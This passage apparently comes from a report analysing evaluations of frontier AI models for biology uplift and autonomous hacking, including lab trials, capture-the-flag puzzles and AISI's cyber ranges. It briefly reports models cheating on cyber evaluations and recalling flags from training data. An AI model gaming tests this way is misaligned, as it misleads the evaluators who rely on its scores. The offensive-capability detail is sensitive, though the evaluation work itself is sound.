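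Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so people with models were right about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

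The gain varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Internet only | With AI models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

In Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave participants the published paper the task depended on. Zhang and colleagues think this left the models with less to add, because participants had to read the paper but not search for it. This is plausible, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If Zhang and colleagues are right, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and an estimate of uplift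 depends on what the control group already has.

With AI, the novices beat specialists on the virology and human pathogen tests, where experts averaged 22.2% and 31.0% respectively. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. On many tasks, the models alone did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while the novices using models scored 25.3%.

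Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results may partly reflect who they were. Some participants in the study had evaluated language models or practised writing prompts before, so ordinary novices might gain less.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The trial showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for the model to improve the results.

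*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and far more people. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and offered 39 four-hour sessions to 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

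Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only non-pathogenic materials. Participants received goals without procedures and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, set in advance, was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

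Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The counts for individual tasks in this table follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
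| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if the models made no difference. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding dropouts weakens the protection random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

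The design meets much of what Peppin and colleagues asked for in a control group. The internet-only participants had the same laboratory, hours and goals as the other group, and could use videos, databases and textbooks. But neither group could email an expert or post a question on a forum, which a real novice might do. The trial also didn't cover the whole process. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory, left out the step of acquiring materials, and had people do the steps as separate tasks rather than one continuous project.

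### What nine successes can show

The main result has a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had used pilot simulations to plan for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Only nine people finished across both groups, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

This made the trial insensitive. Five people in the internet group finished, so under the researchers' statistical test, the AI group needed at least 13 successes out of 77 for a significant result. That is a success rate of 16.9%, more than two and a half times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

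The estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, but the data are also compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They therefore don't support reading "no significant difference" as "no uplift".

The trial still suggests that a fivefold uplift in completing the sequence is very unlikely for these novices, with these models and eight weeks. Anthropic used a fivefold gain as the threshold for its planning trial. At five times the internet group's success rate, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished, and four did.

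After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. The model uses results from the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the harder ones. This is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree on all of them, but the DNA results give some reason to doubt that it does.

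### Why the gains shrank in the laboratory

A lack of manual skill doesn't explain well where people got stuck. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, well above what the researchers had expected. Far fewer people assembled the DNA correctly. That task begins with choosing fragments and reagents, which takes no manual skill, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others. Both groups did name YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching.

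A specialist might have caught the models' mistakes. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions and use technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices using models did worse than the models alone. But those novices still gained a lot from the models, so poor use of AI can't be the whole explanation.

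The participants who used the models most in the laboratory also did not do significantly better at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. A trial that randomly gave some participants much longer training with the models would be a better test.

Both studies relied on much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age cannot explain why the computer tasks and the laboratory trial gave such different results. Their age does limit how well the laboratory result applies to 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, with about two weeks left. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles, and models have since improved on cloning questions, so a repeat might turn out differently. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

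The choice of outcome probably explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues counted each correct answer, and Anthropic's graders scored the separate steps of a plan, but the main laboratory outcome gave credit only to people who succeeded at all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells an average of about six days earlier.

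These results are weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that the models gave some help that did not show up in the main outcome. For a threat model that requires a finished virus, however, getting further matters only if more time would have led to success. Hong and colleagues think it might have, but eight weeks was too short to test this.

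### Making uplift trials routine

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety testing should measure harmful uplift as standard. They criticise existing trials, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare. Such trials have been uncommon. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers.

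Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to have at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary resources, the AI model alone, and people with the model. If H is the performance of people alone, A that of the model alone and HA that of people with the model, they define

uplift = HA ÷ H

and

synergy = HA ÷ (the larger of H and A).

On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, people using AI scored 25.3, while the best model scored 49.2 by itself, a synergy of about 0.5. This loss was detectable only because the study included a model-alone condition. Hong and colleagues could not include one because a chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself.

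The uplift ratio works less well when success rates are near zero. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability. In a trial as hard as Hong and colleagues', one lucky participant using AI could produce that result. The ratio also doesn't show the actual success rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the ratio was 5.4, but people using AI still got more than 70% of the questions wrong.

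Their statistical advice would help more. Missing a dangerous effect costs more than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

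n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

If p₁ is the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues observed, detecting a fivefold uplift takes about 45 people per group, which they had, and detecting a doubling takes about 440. Whether their trial was too small therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, which researchers have to settle with a threat model before the trial begins.

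Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible effects all lie within limits set in advance. The plausible effects in the laboratory result extended up to 2.62, so it could support a claim that uplift was below fivefold, but not that it was below twofold.

Trials take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running further trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This would be hard, because in existing trials, models of the same generation with similar benchmark scores produced a ratio of 5.4 on virology questions and 0.79 for the laboratory sequence. A formula fitted to trials on a computer could badly overestimate how much the same models help novices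 in a laboratory, and there are very few laboratory trials to use for fitting a better one.

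## Hacking puzzles and simulated networks with a planted route

Unlike laboratory work, hacking is something a language model can do by itself. Evaluators can give it a command line, have it attack computers they own and see whether it succeeds, without having to recruit volunteers or grade written plans. Most evaluators began with capture-the-flag challenges.

The model has to find and exploit a planted weakness to reach the flag, a short string of text. Human hackers have competed at these puzzles since the 1990s, so evaluators could borrow a familiar format.

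Capture-the-flag puzzles became the standard cyber test largely because they are easy to score. A program compares the model's text with the flag, so nobody has to write a rubric and there is little room to dispute the result. Evaluators can also reset the system and run the same puzzle again. US AISI (2024), the American government's testing institute, used a public puzzle set called Cybench for the cyber part of its pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on results from ten models with five attempts at each of 71 puzzles, a total of 3,550 attempts scored without a human marker.

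AISI, the British institute, sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 that it uses for comparisons over time:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
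| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

These levels make progress easy to follow. According to the AI Security Institute, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice level in late 2023. By late 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time, and one had solved an expert puzzle.

### What a puzzle leaves out

A puzzle's designer has already done part of the attacker's work. The model knows which system to attack and that the system has a weakness. In a company network, it would have to decide which machines are worth attacking. It might find a password on one machine and need to recognise, much later, that it opens another. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that even expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. Irregular's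 *Introducing SOLVE+* makes the same distinction and estimates that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular builds tests of long attacks, so it has an interest in the argument, but its estimate is in line with AISI's.

Puzzles test recovery from dead ends to some extent. The longest in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, and a model that can't abandon a failed idea is unlikely to solve it. But a mistake in one puzzle has no effect on the next. In a network, a model that overlooks something early may get stuck later, and it has to work out for itself that the problem lies several steps back.

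A flag doesn't show how the model got it, either. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the model recalled the flag from its training data. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read the record of a run as well as its score.

### Two simulated networks

AISI built cyber ranges to test what the puzzles omit. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network but no login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. This is only a rough guide to difficulty because it isn't a measured human baseline.

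"Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. Some of the steps take place on ordinary office-type systems, which the model must get through before it reaches the industrial equipment.

Both ranges contain a planted route, a sequence of weaknesses that leads from the starting point to the goal, so the builders can count how many steps a model completes. No model finished The Last Ones before April 2026, so counting only completed runs would have given every earlier model a score of zero. Counting steps still showed differences between those models, which avoided the floor effect that Hong and colleagues encountered in their laboratory trial.

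The AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported in 2025 how models did on each of the first three flags of a nine-flag range in isolation. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest flag but seldom got the other two. At that point, they were failing at individual stages even when they didn't have to link them together.

### From half the network to all of it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed at the end of April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5's first results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds the results from May, after AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview.

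| Reported | Model | Puzzles | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Among the best models of February 2026 | 0 of 10 completed, 16 steps on average |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 52.4% at expert level | 0 of 10 completed, 16 steps or fewer on average |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 73% at expert level | 3 of 10 completed, 22 steps on average |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% at expert level | 2 of 10 completed, about 22 steps on average |
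| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five of the six longest puzzles solved every time | 3 of 10 completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | All six of the longest puzzles solved every time | 6 of 10 completed |

The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Small differences in this table mean little. The Decoder gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on expert puzzles, while AISI's April post gives it 73%. There are so few expert puzzles that adding or removing one would be enough to cause that difference. The Decoder also reports that the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error. The difference between 3 completions and 2 is surely within the margin of error too, since ten runs leave a wide range of plausible success rates.

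Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the complete runs. It may be that the middle of the range contains something difficult, and that a model which gets past it usually finishes. This can't be confirmed from the average, because the seven runs may have stopped in very different places.

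Mythos Preview's April scores of 73% on isolated tasks and 30% on the 32-step range are not on the same scale, because finishing the range requires success at every step. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, understandably took them to mean that the model was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled more with complex attack chains. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each one to finish the range 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time. These are not estimates of Mythos Preview's skill, but they show how small a gain in reliability could double the completion rate, and the newer checkpoint did double it within weeks.

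### Where the two kinds of test agreed

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close together at the top of both the puzzles and the range, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind on both. The range therefore added little to what the puzzle scores already showed about which models were most capable.

Repeated attempts at puzzles may also provide evidence about long attacks, which depend on consistency. McFadyen and colleagues counted a puzzle as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, then measured how consistently it solved the puzzles within reach. Newer models had more puzzles within reach and solved them more consistently, and both gains were concentrated in the harder puzzles. A single average score doesn't show how consistent a model is, because a model that solves the same half of the puzzles every time gets the same 50% as one that solves every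 puzzle half the time.

The puzzles were less useful for measuring how far the best models had come. By May, these models solved nearly everything, so AISI could no longer calculate the length of task they could complete unless it held them to a low token budget. Expert puzzles still left some room for improvement, with scores of around 70%. AISI notes that models easily complete some tasks that people find difficult and struggle with others that people do quickly, so the longest puzzles are evidently not the hardest for a model. On The Last Ones, the completion rate rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between two versions of one model, a difference that would not have appeared on puzzles the model already solved every time.

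### Where they disagreed

The clearest disagreement came in July 2026, when AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Model | Closest match on puzzles | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
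| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of puzzle difficulty. On the range, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then made no further progress. Both open models therefore looked closer to the frontier on puzzles than on the longer task. Puzzle scores alone would have put GLM-5.2 four months behind, rather than the nearly seven months estimated from the range. This matters for policy because AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available to anyone.

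The difference in token budgets probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The puzzles had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, against 100 million for the range. But when AISI repeated the puzzle comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 puzzles, each open model still matched the same closed model as before.

AISI nevertheless treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles. A network that happened to suit Anthropic's models would distort the whole comparison, while one odd puzzle among 70 would have little effect. AISI's other ranges gave broadly consistent results, which makes such a distortion less likely.

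A run can also stall for two reasons, and AISI says the record of steps can't distinguish them. The model may lack the hacking skill the next step requires, or be unable to keep planning and acting coherently for so long. GLM-5.2's puzzle scores give some reason to suspect the second, because they showed no general lack of skill compared with Opus 4.6. But the puzzles may not test the particular skill it needed after step 11. Evaluators could find out by starting the model at the step where it stalled, with everything it should have collected by then. If it succeeds, it has the skill and the length of the task was the problem. AISI's earlier practice of scoring flags in isolation would suit this test well.

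Cooling Tower shows why the cause of a failure matters. In April 2026, neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it. Both got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial equipment, so the range barely tested whether they could attack that equipment. For an evaluator interested in industrial control systems, a separate puzzle on that subject would have been more informative than the whole range. Mythos Preview could also complete a range of 32 steps before it could complete Cooling Tower, which has seven. The number of steps is a poor guide to how two ranges compare, because builders decide what to count as a step.

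The next open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap with the most capable American models. In joint tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and AISI, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models.

Kimi K3's other results show that isolated tasks can reveal a weakness that a range doesn't. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark, a model tries to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, which simulates an entire company's network. The Last Ones therefore doesn't seem to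 require the ability to write attacks of that difficulty, and a completed run is no evidence that a model has it.

### An easier target than a real company

In its April post, AISI concluded from the completed runs that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it access to the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

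One reason is that AISI's ranges lack the defenses a real company may have, such as staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks suspicious activity. The ranges also reward persistence and don't test stealth, because a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. It can try one approach after another, while a real attacker who did the same might lose access before finding one that works.

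This limitation also affects ranges outside AISI. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used two exercises from a commercial platform, one of which imitates a technology company with about 20 machines, and reports that the attacking AI agent completed both when no defender opposed it. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. By July the leading models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. AISI says it is building ranges with active defences.

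Whether granting access makes the test too easy depends on the threat model. An outside attacker has to get into the network first, and The Last Ones does not test that stage. But the insiders in Gekker and colleagues' example already have access and lack only the ability to spread between machines. Starting inside the network is the right design for that threat, because the range tests almost exactly the ability they lack.

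The planted route is harder to defend as realistic, since a real network may have no way through. CAISI lists the "intentional attack path" among the differences between The Last Ones and real environments. On a range, a model is right to keep searching because there is always something to find. On a real network, it might use its whole budget on machines with no usable weakness, and it would have to judge when to move on. But without the planted route, evaluators could not say that a model had completed 16 of 32 steps, or tell whether a model that found nothing had failed or there was nothing to find.

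## Hacking tests with no planted weakness

In 2026 two evaluators tried to measure hacking without planting a weakness. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, published in June, describes a benchmark of the same name made of challenges on real products. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones.

Builders who plant a weakness know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is to find. Irregular says planted flaws therefore give both a lower and an upper bound on a model's capability, because a model that succeeds has at least the skill required and one that fails has less. This claim is slightly too strong, since a poor scaffold can also cause a failure, but an impossible task can be ruled out as the cause.

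A test with a planted weakness shows only whether a model can find what somebody hid. Some tests use real flaws that researchers have already documented, but a model may remember the published solution. Evaluators can also have models search current software and count the new flaws they find. Finding a new flaw is strong evidence of skill but a poor basis for comparing models, because the result depends on luck, which software the operators chose and how they set up the model. Once the flaw is public, nobody can use it to test discovery again. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack, because the faulty code may never run in the product as people use it.

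### Real products under fixed conditions

Each FrontierCyber challenge gives the model a real product, such as a phone, a router or a database, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. It specifies the model's starting access, tools and budget, but not how to reach the goal. In one challenge, the model starts with the access of an ordinary app with no special permissions on a physical phone, and has to retrieve a file from the downloads folder. Where possible, the products keep their normal defences. Irregular hides a flag that the model can reach only by achieving the goal, so success is as easy to check as in a capture-the-flag challenge.

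Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is. Before any model runs, it rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, based on how closely researchers have studied the product, how often they have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. Afterwards, it compares the ratings with the models' results. Any single rating may be wrong, so Irregular judges a model by its results across the whole set of challenges.

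A model may also find a real flaw and still miss the goal. To record such partial progress, Irregular leaves evidence markers in the systems, such as unusual file names and database entries. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. The markers measure partial progress, as counting steps did on The Last Ones, but less precisely, because nobody knows how many steps remain. Experts still have to interpret many unfinished attacks.

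Real products also change. An update may close the only way in, or someone may publish a flaw that models previously had to discover. Irregular therefore ties every result to a snapshot, a dated record of the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. If one model attempts a snapshot in June and another attempts it in September, Irregular doesn't treat their scores as comparable, because research published in between may have made the challenges easier. To compare a new model with one from two years ago on FrontierCyber, a developer would have to run the old model again, whereas on WMDP it could use the old score.

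### Small gains on short challenges, large gains on long ones

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the FrontierCyber, Atomic Challenges and CyScenarioBench suites. Atomic Challenges are short, separate tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten longer attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures.

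| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
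| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

The success rate more than doubled on the scenarios and the real products. An evaluator with only the short challenges would have missed most of the change.

Realism is probably only part of the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85% in two of the three short categories, which left a newer model little room to improve. Harder short challenges might have shown a wider gap. Because errors compound over a long task, a rise from 94% to 100% on single steps could also produce a much larger gain on the scenarios by itself.

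Astra hardly improved on the evasion challenges, though there was plenty of room for improvement. This suggests that it got much better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection. The difference was visible in the separate short challenges but would not have been visible in the overall FrontierCyber score.

The results also cast doubt on Irregular's predictions of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but the order of the three lower bands doesn't seem to match how difficult the challenges were for these models.

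Neither model solved any Elite challenges, but that band must be small. GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most about 17% of the challenges in any other band, so its 34 successes imply that those bands hold roughly 200 of the 226 challenges. A score of zero also can't show whether the Elite challenges were too hard for Astra or had no solution. Astra's successes prove that at least 86 challenges can be solved. Failures on the others are mostly ambiguous, except where Irregular deliberately used an older version of a product with a known flaw.

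Astra also discovered several previously unknown flaws, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone, so it can't simply have remembered published solutions. In the browser test, however, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, a layer of protection that confines a web page's code. The flaw alone would not have let an attacker take over the browser as people normally run it.

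Irregular sells evaluation services and says that several leading AI developers use its testing platform. It also worked with OpenAI on this assessment and praised the company's commitment to testing. These are reasons to want confirmation from someone else, and AISI's results three months later provide some.

### A company network with no intended way in

AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows networks for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protection software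 on the machines.

AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a test of whether models can find and exploit an attack route by themselves when nobody has intentionally planted one. The models started with a machine connected to a research network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the network, and recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password served as proof. AISI told them only the goal.

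GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its median was about 15 hours.

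GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret on their own, because the network might have had no way through. The newer models' successes show that there was a way through, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed at a task that was possible. When a test has no planted weakness, evaluators may often have to wait for a stronger model to succeed before they can interpret a weaker one's failures.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20. But all 23 successes came on the same network, so they provide little evidence about how many other networks the models could break into. FrontierCyber covers far more targets, although many of them are single products rather than whole companies.

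AISI also reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and interprets it as a sign of stronger problem-solving. That is plausible, but models may also have less reason to do original research on a range with a planted route.

### The weakness nobody planted

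Zero Energy did contain one unintended weakness, an error in the router's settings that let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI describes this starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that the models began as if an attacker had already got inside, though they still had no login details.

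Such errors are harder to catch when builders don't plant a route. Builders who plant one know what a solution should look like and can spot a shortcut. Otherwise, they may not learn how their network can be attacked until they watch a model do it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review missed the error. Citing another outlet's summary, it adds that the NCSC had found no complete route to the goal in the design. Even a careful review of a design can miss a mistake made while building it.

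Real companies misconfigure routers too, so using the error wasn't unrealistic in itself. But the error meant that Zero Energy tested what a model can do from inside a network, which suits the insider threat that Gekker and colleagues describe. It doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside. The comparison between models is probably still valid, because the error was in the range itself and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage. AISI's failed prediction is harder to interpret, because models may have improved faster than AISI expected, or the error may have made the range easier than AISI thought.

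AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models starting both outside and inside it. This would separate the ability to get in from the ability to do damage afterwards.

### Other differences from a real company

Help Net Security and Mathur describe many other limitations of the test, some of which made the task easier than a real attack and some harder.

| Condition of the test | Probable effect |
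|---|---|
| No security staff, and no people or AI systems responding to the attack | Easier, because a model could raise alarms without losing access |
| Windows protections including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, switched off for technical reasons | Easier |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully updated network |
| Small network without real users or neglected old systems | Unclear, since there was less to search but also less to exploit |
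| No cloud services, which most organisations now use | Unclear |
| No internet access | Harder, because models couldn't look anything up |
| No human guidance, and room for a better scaffold or larger budget | Harder |

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also switched off, which is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models. The goal was narrow. The models had to recover an administrator's password in scrambled form, which demonstrates control of the research network, but they didn't have to steal research or disrupt the company. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

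The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since better elicitation could only reveal more, but it isn't a minimum success rate against real companies. A company with alert staff and every Windows protection switched on might stop an attack that worked on Zero Energy, and the test can't show how often that would happen.

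### Two uses of "hardened"

Irregular concluded in September that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network in every run it finished. The two organisations probably meant different things by "hardened", so these findings may not conflict.

Irregular doesn't define the phrase. Its benchmark includes phones, browsers and other products that security researchers have studied for years, and many of its challenges require a model to find a new flaw in the product itself. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened because of how its builders designed and configured the network. A network of many machines gives an attacker more places to look, and small errors in how the machines trust one another can combine to let the attacker through. Zero Energy wasn't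 fully hardened, since some Windows protections were switched off and updates were missing.

Both findings can therefore be true. A model might get through a well-designed company network and still fail against the best-protected individual products. Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern at a lower level of difficulty, completing The Last Ones but never achieving the most severe outcome on ExploitBench. Differences in budget or scaffold between Irregular and AISI may also have contributed to the different findings.

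The word matters because OpenAI uses it in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either develop working attacks, without human help, on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Diario TI reports that OpenAI classifies both Astra models as Critical.

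Irregular's conclusion seems to count against that classification if "hardened" means fully hardened. Zero Energy supports it if a well-configured simulation counts as a hardened target, because the models had only a goal and devised the attack themselves. The test results can't show which reading is right. A threshold that depends on the word "hardened" should specify which defences a target must have and whether someone must be watching for intruders.

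### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

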